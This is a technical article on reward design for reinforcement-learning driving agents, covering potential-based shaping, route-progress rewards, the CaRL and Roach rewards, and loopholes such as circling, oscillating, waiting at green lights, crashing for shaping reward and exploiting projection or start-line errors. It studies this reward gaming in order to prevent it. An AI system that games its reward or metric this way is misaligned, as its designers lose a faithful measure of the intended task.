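Of the two terms in the shaping total, γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), the first depends on where the car ends up after N steps. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this leftover term can change the best policy. In the example, an agent in a state with potential zero chooses between two endings:

| Ending | Base reward | Potential | Reward with shaping, γ = 0.99 | Same, with final potential set to zero |
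|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1,000 | 990 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 10 | 109.9 | 100 |

Ending B is better under the base reward, but the shaped reward favours A for any γ above 10/99. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends makes B rank above A again. Grześ had earlier proposed removing the shaping reward from the last step, but that only moves the problem to the states just before the end.

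Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can reward crashing. If a car with 500 metres to go has a potential of −50 and crashes, it immediately earns 50 points of shaping reward. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes the same effect in a small grid task, where an agent receives extra reward for breaking a decoration. The best policy doesn't change, because a car that drives on collects the same 50 points along the way. But a learner that has never reached the destination may favour crashing for a while.

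Potential-based shaping can fail when episodes have a time limit. Grześ points out that if an episode ends after a fixed number of steps, the car's state at that moment is also a terminal state. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the destination but not when time runs out, circling can score higher than arriving. Suppose the potential is the distance covered, in tens of metres, and arriving earns 10 points. Without discounting, a car that arrives totals 10 points, while one that circles at 990 metres, ten metres short of the destination, until time runs out totals 99. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 200 steps, the totals are 3.7 and 13.3. Circling scores higher for any limit below about 327 steps. With longer limits, discounting makes the leftover potential too small to outweigh the reward for arriving.

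*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately leaves these final potentials in place to try to speed up learning, which gives up the guarantee. That may be reasonable where the potential is reliable, but it could also lead a car to loiter near its destination.

The right potential for the last state also depends on the learning algorithm. If the algorithm treats the time limit as truncation and adds an estimate of future reward, the designer should keep the ordinary potential there, because the estimate already contains −Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term. Setting the potential to zero would introduce an error. For example, a car that runs out of time with 500 metres to go would gain a calculated 49.5 points at γ = 0.99.

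### Leaving out the discount factor

If a designer leaves out γ, as in the original CARLA reward, while the agent still discounts its return, collecting the terms for each state gives a total of

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The weights (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ and so on add up to 1, so the second part is an average of the potentials of the states the car visits, with earlier states counting more. The omission therefore favours reaching high-potential states quickly and staying there.

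It does not by itself make oscillation the best policy. Suppose the car shuttles between two places whose potentials differ by Δ, starting at the lower one. It earns

Δ − γΔ + γ²Δ − … = Δ/(1 + γ)

At γ = 0.99 this is about half of Δ. A car that advances once and stays there earns all of Δ.

Leaving out γ becomes harmful when the designer also sets the potential to zero at a destination that would otherwise have the highest potential. With distance covered as the potential, the last step of the 1,000-metre drive takes the potential from 99 to zero, so the agent loses 99 points. It loses nothing by waiting ten metres short, so an arrival bonus of 10 is far too small. With γ restored, waiting carries a penalty of 0.99 points per step, which also adds up to 99 over time, so any positive bonus makes arriving better. Using minus the remaining distance as the potential avoids this problem because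 it is already zero at the destination, which is why leaving out γ did no such harm in the original CARLA reward.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer who doesn't know a good potential in advance may let the software revise it as the agent learns. Loops can then return if the software uses the wrong version of the potential. Suppose there is no discounting, place A has potential 0, and place B has potential 1. The car earns 1 point by driving from A to B. The software then lowers B's potential to 0, and the car drives back. If the software uses the current values to calculate the reward for the return leg, that leg earns 0 points, so the car gains a point from the round trip.

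Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, give the correction:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is the time when the agent arrived in the old state and t′ is the time when it arrives in the new one. In the example, the agent now loses the 1 point it earned by arriving at B when it leaves, however B's potential has changed since. The sum then telescopes as before.

Devlin and Kudenko tested shaping with changing potentials in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the goal. Some agents also received shaping from a potential that took a new random value between 0 and 50 every time they entered a square. For others, the random potential tended to be higher further from the goal. Over 100 repeats of 1,000 episodes, all the groups learned the 41-step route, though the misleading potentials slowed learning.

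Many algorithms complicate this by storing past steps in a replay buffer and learning from them again later. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) distinguishes two ways of updating the stored rewards. If the software recalculates the new state's potential but keeps the old value for the state the agent left, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If it recalculates both with the current potential, each version of the reward is ordinary potential-based shaping. But the rewards then change during learning, and the theorem doesn't establish how well the agent will learn from them.

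The learned potential that stopped an agent from looping in Harutyunyan and colleagues' grid experiment depends on the action as well as the state. By the same reasoning as Devlin and Kudenko's, shaping lowers each action's value by its current potential, which can change which action looks best. Harutyunyan and colleagues correct for the potential's initial value, but their method sets this to zero, so the correction does nothing. Their experiment still shows that the method can work, but the method lacks the general guarantee they describe.

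### When the learner gets stuck

Even when potential-based shaping is implemented correctly, it only preserves which policy is best, and training may not find that policy. Suppose a car is in a car park with its destination 50 metres away behind a fence. The only road out first takes it to a point 250 metres from the destination. The potential is minus the straight-line distance to the destination, in tens of metres, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

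The car earns 0.05 points per step by standing at the fence, but loses 0.94 points over the first 10 metres of the way out. By the furthest point, 20 steps later, it has lost about 15 points. If it drives on to the destination, it earns all of this back plus the arrival reward, so leaving is still the best policy. But a learner that tries only a few steps in that direction only loses points.

Such a car might circle beside the fence, even though circling would earn no more than leaving and would miss the arrival reward. An observer watching from above could mistake this for reward farming. *Think before Go* describes similar behaviour in its robots, which can get stuck turning left and right or backtracking in ambiguous corridors. Going back and forth earns nothing from the distance term and loses points for time, so the reward does not encourage it.

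A potential based on the shortest drivable path removes this trap. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite an earlier navigation experiment in which, at the highest speed of 9 metres per second, agents succeeded in 0% of attempts with straight-line distance and 43.75% with shortest-path distance.

Another approach is to push the agent away from places where it gets stuck. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) compares related attempts and uses the end point of the one that got closer to the goal as an estimate of where the trap is. The reward then discourages the agent from going there. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) objects that this may create new traps and isn't guaranteed to solve the original problem. It proposes a learned potential whose influence fades during training, which limits the damage from early errors.

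### Scaling and shifting the potential

Recent experiments suggest that details irrelevant to the theorem can determine whether an agent learns at all. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) considers the first time a learner tries an action. If all its estimates begin at the same value Q₀, the estimate for that action rises only if the reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. To guide the agent usefully, the shaped reward should therefore be above this threshold when the agent moves toward the goal and below it when the agent moves away or stands still.

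A potential equal to minus the remaining distance fails this test when Q₀ is zero, because standing still with 500 metres to go earns 0.5 points. To fix this, Müller and Kudenko add a constant, b/(γ − 1), to the potential of every state that doesn't end the episode. This changes every reward by b, except on the last step. On the example road, with γ = 0.99 and b = −1, the constant is 100 and the potential becomes the distance covered. At the halfway point, a step forward then earns 0.49 points, standing still loses 0.5 and a step back loses 1.49.

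But the potential at the destination has to stay at zero. The agent now loses 99 points when it arrives, or 89 with a 10-point arrival bonus. The best policy is still to arrive, because waiting forever loses more in total, but the learner takes a large loss the first time it arrives. Müller and Kudenko warn that the shift can have this effect, and derive that, with Q₀ at zero, the potential's size should stay below the reward for reaching the goal. Scaling the potential down can satisfy this limit, but the shift is still needed.

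Their main experiment used a grid with a time limit of 250 steps and γ = 0.95. The potential came from the exact number of moves to the goal, so it was a perfect guide. In one version, the agent earned 1 point at the goal and nothing elsewhere. They tried starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1, each with several shifts and five training runs. Only the shift that matched the starting estimate led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

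In the other version, the agent lost 1 point per step. With estimates starting at zero, the recommended shift lowers the potential by 20, so the agent gets a large positive reward wherever an episode ends, even if time runs out. Some runs learned the route quickly, but others got stuck oscillating into a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

This is a recorded case of oscillation under potential-based shaping, with the final potential set to zero as the theory requires. The agent's state was its grid position and did not include the time remaining, so it probably credited the square with a reward caused by the time limit. Müller and Kudenko expect the agent to find the real goal eventually, but not within the training they gave it. Treating the time limit as truncation and keeping the ordinary potential might also have prevented the problem, but they did not test this.

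They did not see it in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car has to swing back and forth in a valley to build enough speed to climb out. The agent used a neural network, lost 1 point per step and had 200 steps per episode. The potential was the car's speed, so the car gained shaping reward as it sped up and lost it as it slowed down. Across ten runs per setting, the agent solved the task reliably only with the unshifted potential or a shift of b = 1, and b = 1 worked best. Speed can therefore be a useful hint when the designer puts it in the potential rather than the base reward.

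Müller and Kudenko's follow-up, *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, tests how much a wrong potential matters. An AI model compares pairs of images of a simulated robot arm and picks the one closer to the goal, and the software learns a potential from these choices. The potential is kept below 0.9, and the goal reward is 1. In a door-opening task, they replaced the model with a simulated judge whose accuracy they could set, and ran each setting 20 times. Even when every judgement was wrong, the agents learned to open the door. These agents tended to do worse at first than agents trained without shaping but later overtook them, perhaps because the shaping made them explore more.

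A correct potential does not guarantee an improvement either. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a trading game whose best possible returns are known exactly, and makes those returns the potential. Five agents trained with this shaping and five without it. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in only three of the five pairs. These are too few runs to rule out either a useful benefit or harm.

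In *RECREG* (2026), a study of learning under safety rules, an automatically generated potential made training slightly less stable and the final policy worse. With a different learning algorithm, the agent collapsed into the safest possible behaviour and earned no reward.

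## What changes when reward is tied to progress along the route?

Rewarding progress along a fixed route removes the reward for circling a city block. The designer chooses the route in advance and rewards the car according to its position along it, so a lap that brings the car back to the same place adds nothing. Unlike potential-based shaping, this progress reward can be the base reward.

### From a position on the map to a distance along the route

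Simulators often store a route as a list of waypoints joined by straight segments. At every step, the software projects the car onto the route, which means it finds the point on this line closest to the car. The car's progress, s, is the distance along the line from the start to that point.

For a segment from waypoint A to waypoint B and a car at P, the closest point lies a fraction u of the way along the segment:

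u = (P − A)·(B − A)/|B − A|², limited to between 0 and 1

The software repeats this for other segments, keeps the closest point, and adds the lengths of the earlier segments to that point's distance along its own segment. Suppose a 20-metre segment runs due east from the 500-metre mark, and the car is 8 metres east and 3 metres north of that mark. Then u = (8 × 20 + 3 × 0)/400 = 0.4, so s is 500 + 0.4 × 20 = 508 metres, with nothing added for the 3 metres north.

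ROAR's *Reward Function*, a documentation page on training driving agents in a simulator, describes a reward equal to 20 times the distance the agent has gained along a closed circuit of waypoints since the last step. ROAR calls this a velocity reward, and the distance gained in a fixed time step is indeed proportional to the car's speed along the route. Unlike a plain speed reward, it becomes negative when the car goes backwards along the circuit.

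Projecting the agent's position onto a single line also removes the loophole on bends described earlier, because driving out and back now covers the same stretch of the line in opposite directions and the rewards cancel. Weaving earns nothing extra, because swinging from side to side does not increase s.

### Three ways to reward progress

A designer can turn s into a reward in at least three ways. The most direct is to reward the signed change, which subtracts points when the car retreats:

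reward = s now − s at the last step

A second option is to reward the car only for reaching a new furthest point. The software records the largest distance s reached along the route as m and rewards increases in m. The car isn't penalized for retreating, but it also gets no reward for covering the same ground again. A third option is to divide the route into n equal parts with a checkpoint at the end of each. The car receives 1/n of the total reward when it crosses the next checkpoint in order, and each checkpoint gives a reward only once.

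All three limit the total reward to the length of the route, L. The signed changes add up to the final s minus the starting s, which can't exceed L. With discounting, the total is a weighted average of the later values of s, minus the starting value, so the same limit applies. Increases in m add up in the same way, and m can't exceed L either. For checkpoints, n rewards of L/n add up to L. On a closed circuit like ROAR's, where the car is supposed to keep going round, the limit applies to each lap.

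The table gives undiscounted totals calculated for the 1,000-metre road, with 1 point per 10 metres or ten checkpoints worth 10 points each.

| Trip | Signed change | New furthest point | Ordered checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the destination | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| To 600 m, back to 550 m, then to the destination | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| To 600 m, back to 550 m, then stop | 55 | 60 | 60 |
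| To 500 m, then repeatedly to 520 m and back | 50 | 52 | 50 |

The car in the last row never totals more than 52 points, however long it keeps shuttling. The three rewards differ more in the guidance they give during the drive. The signed change penalises a car that has to reverse out of a dead end, though the car earns the points back later. The other two don't penalise reversing, but they give the agent no guidance while it drives over ground it has already covered. Checkpoints also give no guidance between one and the next, so spacing them widely brings back some of the difficulty of rewarding only arrival.

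Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, use the signed change to train simulated one-tenth-scale racing cars:

reward = β × (change in s)/(length of the track)

The limit is explicit here because β, set to 0.5, is the total progress reward for a whole lap. The agent also gains 1 point for completing the lap and loses 1 point for a crash.

*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) combines signed changes in distance with ordered checkpoints. It rewards a racing drone for reducing its distance to the centre of the next gate, and switches the target to the following gate once the drone has passed through. On each leg, equal movements toward and away from the gate cancel out, so the total progress reward for the race is limited to roughly the sum of the straight-line distances between gates. This reward requires only the gates in order, not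 a reference path.

### Why the agent may need a record of past rewards

Suppose two cars are at the 550-metre mark, moving forward at the same speed. One has just reached it for the first time, and the other has already been to 600 metres and come back. If the designer rewards a car only for going further than it has before, the next 50 metres earn the first car 5 points and the second car nothing. An agent that observes only position and speed can't tell these situations apart, so its estimate of future reward will be wrong for at least one of them.

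*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. The robot behaves sub-optimally if its state leaves out earlier requests, and adding that information to the state fixes the problem. For a car, it is enough to add one number, either the furthest point m or the number of checkpoints crossed. *To the Max* (2024) uses a similar extra variable to train agents that maximise the largest reward they receive, because that objective also depends on what has already happened.

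Rewarding the signed change in s does not require such a record, and the agent may not need to observe s. *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fuchs, Song and colleagues, 2020) rewards a racing-game agent for the signed change in its position along the track's centre line. The agent observes its velocity and its angle to the centre line, which largely determine how fast s is changing.

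The effect of a missing record depends on how often the car goes backwards. If it never does, m and s are always equal.

### CaRL and its finite reward

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, make route completion the only source of positive reward for an agent in CARLA:

reward = route completion this step × soft penalties − terminal penalty

Route completion is measured as a percentage, so the whole route is worth 100 points. Each soft penalty multiplies the points for a step by a factor between 0 and 1, which is 1 when the car obeys the rule. The speeding factor, for example, falls steadily from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it, and another factor falls from 1 at the lane centre to 0 at the lane marking. On a 1,000-metre route, a step that covers 1 metre earns 0.1 points with no penalties. If the car is 4 km/h over the limit and halfway between the lane centre and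 the marking, the same step earns 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 points.

Predicted collisions and uncomfortable driving reduce the reward for the next 500 steps. The agent receives no reward while it drives on the pavement or in an oncoming lane.

The episode ends after a serious failure, including a collision, leaving the road, running a red light or stop sign, straying more than 30 metres from the route or standing almost still for more than 90 seconds. The terminal penalty is 1 point for a collision or a red light and zero for the rest. A car that crashes halfway therefore keeps up to 49 points, while one that never sets off gets none. Knox and colleagues criticised driving rewards for this ranking. Jaeger and colleagues keep the penalty small because an untrained agent crashes often and a large penalty would teach it not to start.

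The reward design follows three principles. The obtainable reward is finite, so there are no infinite loops to exploit. The reward specifies what to achieve, not how to drive. The best possible outcome under the reward is also the best under the metric used to judge the agent.

The limit of 100 points holds only if the reward counts just new ground. If it used signed changes in progress, the soft penalties could let a car gain points by driving back and forth. On a 1,000-metre route, a car could drive 20 metres forward legally, earning 2 points, and then reverse over the same stretch at 4 km/h above the limit, losing only 1 point because the speeding factor halves the loss.

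When only new ground is rewarded, the reward depends on how far the agent has already got along the route, which the agent may not know. During development, Jaeger and colleagues gave the remaining route length and several timers to the network that estimates future reward, but not to the policy. The average driving score changed from 42 to 41, well within the variation between training runs. Lacking a record of past progress therefore seems to have done little harm in their setting, probably because cars on these routes rarely need to go back.

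### How Roach's agents learned to wait at green lights

Jaeger and colleagues compare their reward with that of Roach, an earlier CARLA agent that *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) describes. Roach's main reward depends on how closely the car matches a desired speed:

speed reward = 1 − |speed − desired speed|/(6 m/s)

The desired speed is 6 m/s on a clear road and falls to zero as the car approaches an obstacle or a red light. Other terms reduce the reward when the car is off-centre, faces the wrong way or changes its steering.

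A car standing at a red light earns 1 point per step, as much as a car driving perfectly on an open road. When the light turns green, the desired speed rises to 6 m/s, and a car that stays still earns zero until the light turns red again. The car therefore gains reward over each cycle of the light without moving, which makes the cycle a positive loop.

A perfect driver would still earn more by driving on, but driving carries a risk of collision that waiting avoids. Suppose the agent acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99, and the light will change from green to a long red in one second. Waiting works out to be worth about 90 points. Driving perfectly is worth 100, but an agent that crashes about once a minute can expect only about 86, even before any penalty for crashing. With ten seconds of green left, waiting is worth only about 37, so the incentive to wait is strongest when the green phase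 is short or nearly over.

Jaeger and colleagues observed this behaviour in some of the agents they trained with Roach's reward. One was waiting at a green light after about 2 million steps of training. Many agents eventually stopped doing this but still slowed down near green lights. One fully trained agent slowed from 4 to 3 m/s on its approach and sped up to 5 m/s afterwards. Jaeger and colleagues presume it slowed to catch the next red light, though caution at a junction could look the same.

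Under CaRL's reward, waiting at any light earns nothing. The car still has a reason to wait at a red light, because running it would end the episode.

### What the experiments found

The main tests used 36 routes of 1 to 2 kilometres in CARLA, each with 5 to 21 dangerous situations. The agents received accurate information about the surrounding traffic instead of camera images. The tests measured performance with a driving score, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines as the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. A car that completes 80% of a route and hits one other vehicle scores 80 × 0.6 = 48.

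In the most informative experiment, Jaeger and colleagues trained agents with each reward at batch sizes of 256 and 1,024. The batch size is the number of recorded steps that the learning algorithm, PPO, averages over when it updates the policy. They ran training five times per setting and evaluated each trained agent three times. The table gives the average driving score and the standard deviation between runs.

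| Reward | Batch size 256 | Batch size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

At the smaller batch size, Roach's detailed hints helped, and its reward did better. At the larger batch size, agents trained with Roach's reward got stuck standing still on many routes, which gave them good scores for position and heading. By the end of training, they had begun to accelerate but not to steer. Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that larger batches reduce the random variation that would otherwise help an agent escape this behavior.

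Results collapsed with Roach's reward and improved greatly with CaRL's. But the difference between their best results, 38 against 34, could be due to chance, with only five runs each.

Larger batches let Jaeger and colleagues spread training over many simulators. Their final agent learned from 300 million steps and scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach and 7 for Think2Drive, an agent that learns inside its own model of the simulator. A rule-based planner with extra information about the dangerous situations scored 73.

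The systems in the final comparison differ in much more than their reward. Roach trained for 10 million steps with its original training settings and could see 30 metres ahead, while CaRL could see 78 metres ahead. Replacing Roach's settings with a standard set for Atari games alone raised its score from 22 to 33. The Think2Drive result comes from a reimplementation by Jaeger and colleagues, who had to infer several settings because the original code was not public. Increasing CaRL's training data from 10 million to 300 million steps and using a larger batch size raised its score from 31 to 64.

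Most of CaRL's advantage over Roach also came from safer driving, not from getting further along the route. Average route completion rose only from 77% with Roach to 82% with CaRL, while collisions with vehicles fell from 2.42 to 0.36 per kilometre.

Jaeger and colleagues then trained the agent in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded real traffic. It scored 91.3 out of 100 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when they reacted to the car. These were the best results among purely learned planners in the main comparison. A rule-based planner scored slightly higher, at 92.8 and 92.1. The scenes last 15 seconds, and the reward also included a bonus for surviving, so this was not a test of route completion alone.

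A version tuned to nuPlan's metric scored even higher, at 93.9 and 93.1. Besides route completion, it rewarded speed, comfort and safe distances separately, and it trained on twice as much data. Preliminary tests with such a reward went badly in CARLA because the agent could earn the extra rewards by not driving. In nuPlan, the car starts each scene already moving at the human driver's speed, which makes it easier for the agent to learn to drive instead of standing still.

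None of these experiments measured circling or oscillation. Roach's rules would have made circling difficult in any case, because they ended the episode when the car strayed more than 3.5 metres from the lane centre. The argument that CaRL's reward prevents endless loops therefore depends on its 100-point limit. The driving scores show that an agent can learn to drive from such a reward.

The metric can give a car a higher score for stopping partway than for finishing, a weakness that CaRL's reward does not share. A car that completes 60% of a route without an infraction scores 60, but if it went on to finish and hit two vehicles, it would score 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. CARLA changed its scoring in March 2025 because entrants had learned to stop early. The reward and the metric both rank a perfect drive highest, but they can rank imperfect drives differently.

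### Where the urgency comes from

If the total reward is fixed, a slow car earns as much as a fast one unless something else makes time matter. Without discounting, a car that drives the 1,000-metre road at 10 metres per second and one that drives it at 5 both earn 100 points.

Discounting favours the faster car because it collects its points sooner. At γ = 0.99, with one step per second, the discounted total works out to 63 points for the fast car and 43 for the slow one. At γ = 0.999 the totals are 95 and 91, so the incentive to hurry is much weaker. CaRL relies on discounting alone to encourage speed, which Jaeger and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation of their reward. Their agent still averaged 16.4 km/h, compared with 12.5 km/h for the rule-based planner.

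Evans and colleagues' cars also drove faster with a progress reward that did not depend on lap time. On a track without obstacles, cars rewarded only for completing the lap took 10.7 seconds. Adding the centre-line progress reward reduced this to 8.5 seconds, probably because the algorithm discounts later rewards. With obstacles, the lap time fell from 11.1 to 10.0 seconds, but the share of completed laps also fell, from 99.8% to 95.8%. A conventional path follower did most of the steering, so these cars had little opportunity to circle.

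Discounting also gives less weight to distant consequences. CaRL's agent acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99. At its average speed on a 1,000-metre route, all its future progress is worth about 4.6 discounted points, even when most of the route is still ahead. A crash therefore lowers its discounted return by about 5.6 points, including the terminal penalty, which is far less than the undiscounted reward it loses.

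Fuchs and colleagues ran into a similar problem in racing. A car can lap a circuit indefinitely, so its total progress has no limit. They argue that maximising progress closely approximates minimising lap time if the discount factor γ is high enough. A lower γ makes it easier to connect rewards with actions, but it also gives the agent less reason to brake before a bend. Without a penalty for touching walls, their agents scraped along the walls in sharp curves instead of braking. A fixed penalty either had no effect or made the car stand still, depending on its size, but a penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed worked.

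A penalty for each time step gives the car a reason to hurry without relying on γ. If the example car loses 0.1 points per step, the fast drive earns 90 points and the slow one 80, and every extra lap loses points. But like the time penalties described earlier, this one can make crashing attractive. A car 100 metres from its destination has 10 points left to earn, and if it expects to spend more than 90 steps in a queue, the penalties for the rest of the trip exceed those points. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* instead ends the episode with a penalty when the car makes too little progress.

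Adding a separate speed reward would let the car earn points by circling again. A designer can avoid this by multiplying new progress by a factor that rises with speed, for example from 1 at very low speed to 1.2 at the speed limit. The example car could then earn at most 120 points, and circling would still earn nothing because it makes no new progress.

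## How can progress along the route still be gamed or mislead?

A reward for route progress depends on software that locates the car along its route. If the software picks the wrong point on the route, a sideways error of a few metres can become a progress error of hundreds of metres. The measurement and rerouting failures described first are hypothetical examples.

### When the closest point is on the wrong stretch of road

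Suppose a route runs 500 metres east along one side of a wide road, turns round and runs 500 metres back along the other side. The two legs are 10 metres apart, with only paint between them. If we ignore the length of the turn, a car at the 300-metre mark is level with the 700-metre mark on the way back. If it drifts more than 5 metres towards the other side, the closest point on the route jumps to the 700-metre mark, and the software registers 400 metres of progress in one step.

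At 1 point per 10 metres, a reward for the signed change gives the car 40 points for this. The car can't repeat the gain, because it loses 40 points when it drifts back. Signed changes always add up to the last reading minus the first, even if the readings in between are wrong. But the car can keep the 40 points, drive the last 300 metres and finish with the full 100 points after driving only 600 metres.

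A reward for reaching a new furthest point is more sensitive to a brief error. Suppose a route passes through the same junction at 200 metres and again at 700. If one wrong reading on the first pass places the car at 700 metres, the car earns 50 points and its record becomes 700 metres. It then earns nothing for driving the next 500 metres correctly.

The usual guard is a search window, which means the software looks for the closest point on the route only near the car's last known position, say within 20 metres along the route. *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the same idea to drones by projecting the drone's position only onto the line between the previous gate and the next one. The window has to move whenever the simulator moves the car. For example, *Race to Recovery* (2026), which trains simulated one-tenth-scale race cars, starts each new episode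 at a random point on the track. If the software kept the old position, it could look for the car in the wrong place or reward it for the distance between the old position and the new one.

Designers can also cap the progress per step. A car with a top speed of 20 metres per second that acts ten times a second can't advance more than 2 metres in one step, so any larger reading must be wrong. The software should reject such a reading and keep the old position. If it accepts the new position and only trims the reward to 2 metres in either direction, the car can earn reward by driving in a loop. The car on the wide road drives from 300 to 700 metres the proper way and gains 400 metres. It then crosses the paint back to the 300-metre mark and loses only 2. Each lap therefore earns a net reward for 398 metres, whereas the untrimmed rewards would cancel out.

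### Reversing over the start line

On a closed track, the distance reading drops from the track's length to zero at the start line. Suppose a car on a 400-metre track reverses from 1 metre past the line to 1 metre behind it, then drives forward again. The table gives the calculated progress in metres.

| How the software handles the line | Reversing over it | Driving forward over it | Round trip |
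|---|---|---|---|
| Plain difference | +398 | −398 | 0 |
| Plain difference, negatives set to zero | +398 | 0 | +398 |
| Correction for forward crossings only | +398 | +2 | +400 |
| Correction for both directions | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The plain difference has no loop, but it also pays nothing for a proper lap, because the car loses everything it has gained when it crosses the line. A designer who notices this and fixes only the forward crossing lets the car earn a full lap by rocking back and forth. For a track of length L, a correction that works both ways is

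change = ((s now − s before + L/2) mod L) − L/2

where "mod L" means the remainder after dividing by L. For the reversing car, 399 − 1 + 200 is 598, the remainder is 198, and the change is −2. The formula works as long as the car moves less than half a lap between steps.

ROAR gives the details of its distance calculation only in its source code, where such a correction would belong. In the experiments by Evans and colleagues, each episode lasts at most one lap, which limits the damage. Even with a plain difference, a false lap would add just under 0.5 points, while completing the lap earns a separate reward of 1.

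Other designers end the episode when the car goes the wrong way. *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (Bári, 2025) penalises the agent and ends the episode if it turns back, moves backwards along the track or makes too little progress in a given time. But a check for backward movement needs the same correction at the line, because without it, reversing over the line counts as a large step forward.

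### How rerouting reopens the loop

When the car misses a turn, a navigation system recalculates the route, which can suddenly increase the remaining distance. If the reward is the decrease in remaining distance, the designer has to decide how to handle these increases.

Suppose a car reaches a junction 600 metres from its destination and drives past its turn. The new route takes it round a 400-metre block and back to the same junction, so the remaining distance rises to 1,000 metres. The table shows one trip round the block.

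| Event | Remaining distance | Reward if the increase is ignored | Reward if it is charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car misses the turn | 600 → 1,000 m | 0 | −400 |
| Car drives round the block | 1,000 → 600 m | +400 | +400 |
| Total for the lap | | +400 | 0 |

If the designer ignores the increase, the car can miss the turn every time and collect 400 metres' worth of reward per lap. The corrected reward is

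remaining distance before the step − remaining distance after it

where each distance comes from the route in force at that moment. The subtraction has to include the step on which the route changes. The rewards then add up to the first remaining distance minus the last, however often the car changes route. Paying only when the remaining distance falls below its previous minimum also works, because the car had already been within 600 metres.

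Measuring progress as a percentage can hide the same fault. If the software treats each recalculated route as a new one worth 100 points, the lap covers 400 metres of the 1,000-metre route and earns the agent 40 points.

Without discounting, penalizing every increase in remaining distance doesn't change the car's total reward for arriving, even when a closed road forces it to take a longer route. The car earns the penalty back by driving the extra distance. If the designer waives the penalty for closures, the navigation system must keep a record of them. Otherwise, it could send the car back to the same closed road, and the car would earn reward for every approach.

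CaRL, the agent rewarded for route completion, avoids the problem because its route never changes. A wrong turn ends the episode once the car is more than 30 metres from the route.

### How small a speed bonus brings circling back

Adding a speed bonus to an accurate progress reward, however small the bonus, lets a car gain reward by driving in circles unless another term cancels it. Whether circling earns more reward than finishing depends on how far the car still has to go.

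On the 1,000-metre road, suppose a car earns 1 point for each 10-metre step of progress, plus b points for every step at full speed. It receives an arrival bonus B one step after its last progress reward. With m steps left and no time limit, the discounted returns are:

driving on: (1 + b)(1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ) + γᵐB

circling for ever: b/(1 − γ)

Circling earns more when

b > 1/γᵐ − 1 + (1 − γ)B

The calculated thresholds for b are:

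| Steps left | γ = 0.99, B = 0 | γ = 0.99, B = 10 | γ = 0.999, B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.73 | 1.83 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 0.001 |

At γ = 0.99 with no arrival bonus, a car at the start would prefer circling only if the speed bonus b were larger than its progress reward. One step before the destination, a bonus of about 1% of the progress reward is enough. A designer who compares only whole trips from the start could wrongly conclude that the bonus is safe. A penalty of p points for every step replaces b with b − p in both returns, so the car no longer prefers circling once p is at least b.

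The reward used in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) shows why the end of the trip matters. The cars learned to drive on a map of Tartu, Estonia, through self-play, in which the same policy drives many of the cars at once. A car earns 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and up to 0.00025 points for each tenth of a second it moves along the road. Waypoints are about 5 seconds apart, so the movement bonus adds at most about 5% to the reward for each one.

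Collecting the movement bonus forever works out to 0.025 points at a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and 0.25 points at γ = 0.999, the latter being the same as the reward for a waypoint. But if the run continues after a waypoint, circling gains nothing, because the car keeps earning the bonus whether or not it reaches the waypoint. The failures that Sisask and colleagues describe do not include circling. A designer who reused these numbers for a trip that ends at the last waypoint would need to recheck them.

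Removing the advantage of speed can also let a car game the reward. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* adjusts its progress reward so that faster cars don't earn more just because they cover more distance. If a designer did this by simply dividing progress by speed, the reward would depend on how long the car spends approaching or retreating. A car could then make a net gain by approaching slowly and retreating quickly, though it would have little opportunity to do this on a motorway.

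### What an accurate measure leaves out

Weaving normally slows a car's progress along the route, but it may not when the car is behind slow traffic. Suppose a car that could drive at 10 metres per second is following a lorry at 8. The car can drive a path up to 25% longer than the lorry's without falling behind. Swinging 1 metre to each side every 20 metres lengthens its path by only about 2.5%, so a reward based purely on progress gives the agent no reason to stop weaving.

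CaRL's reward discourages weaving because it shrinks as the car moves away from the lane centre. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, the same weave is calculated to lose about 36% of the progress reward. Parked cars can make the middle of the lane a poor place to drive, so in nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, Jaeger and colleagues removed this penalty within half a metre of the centre, which also allows a slight weave.

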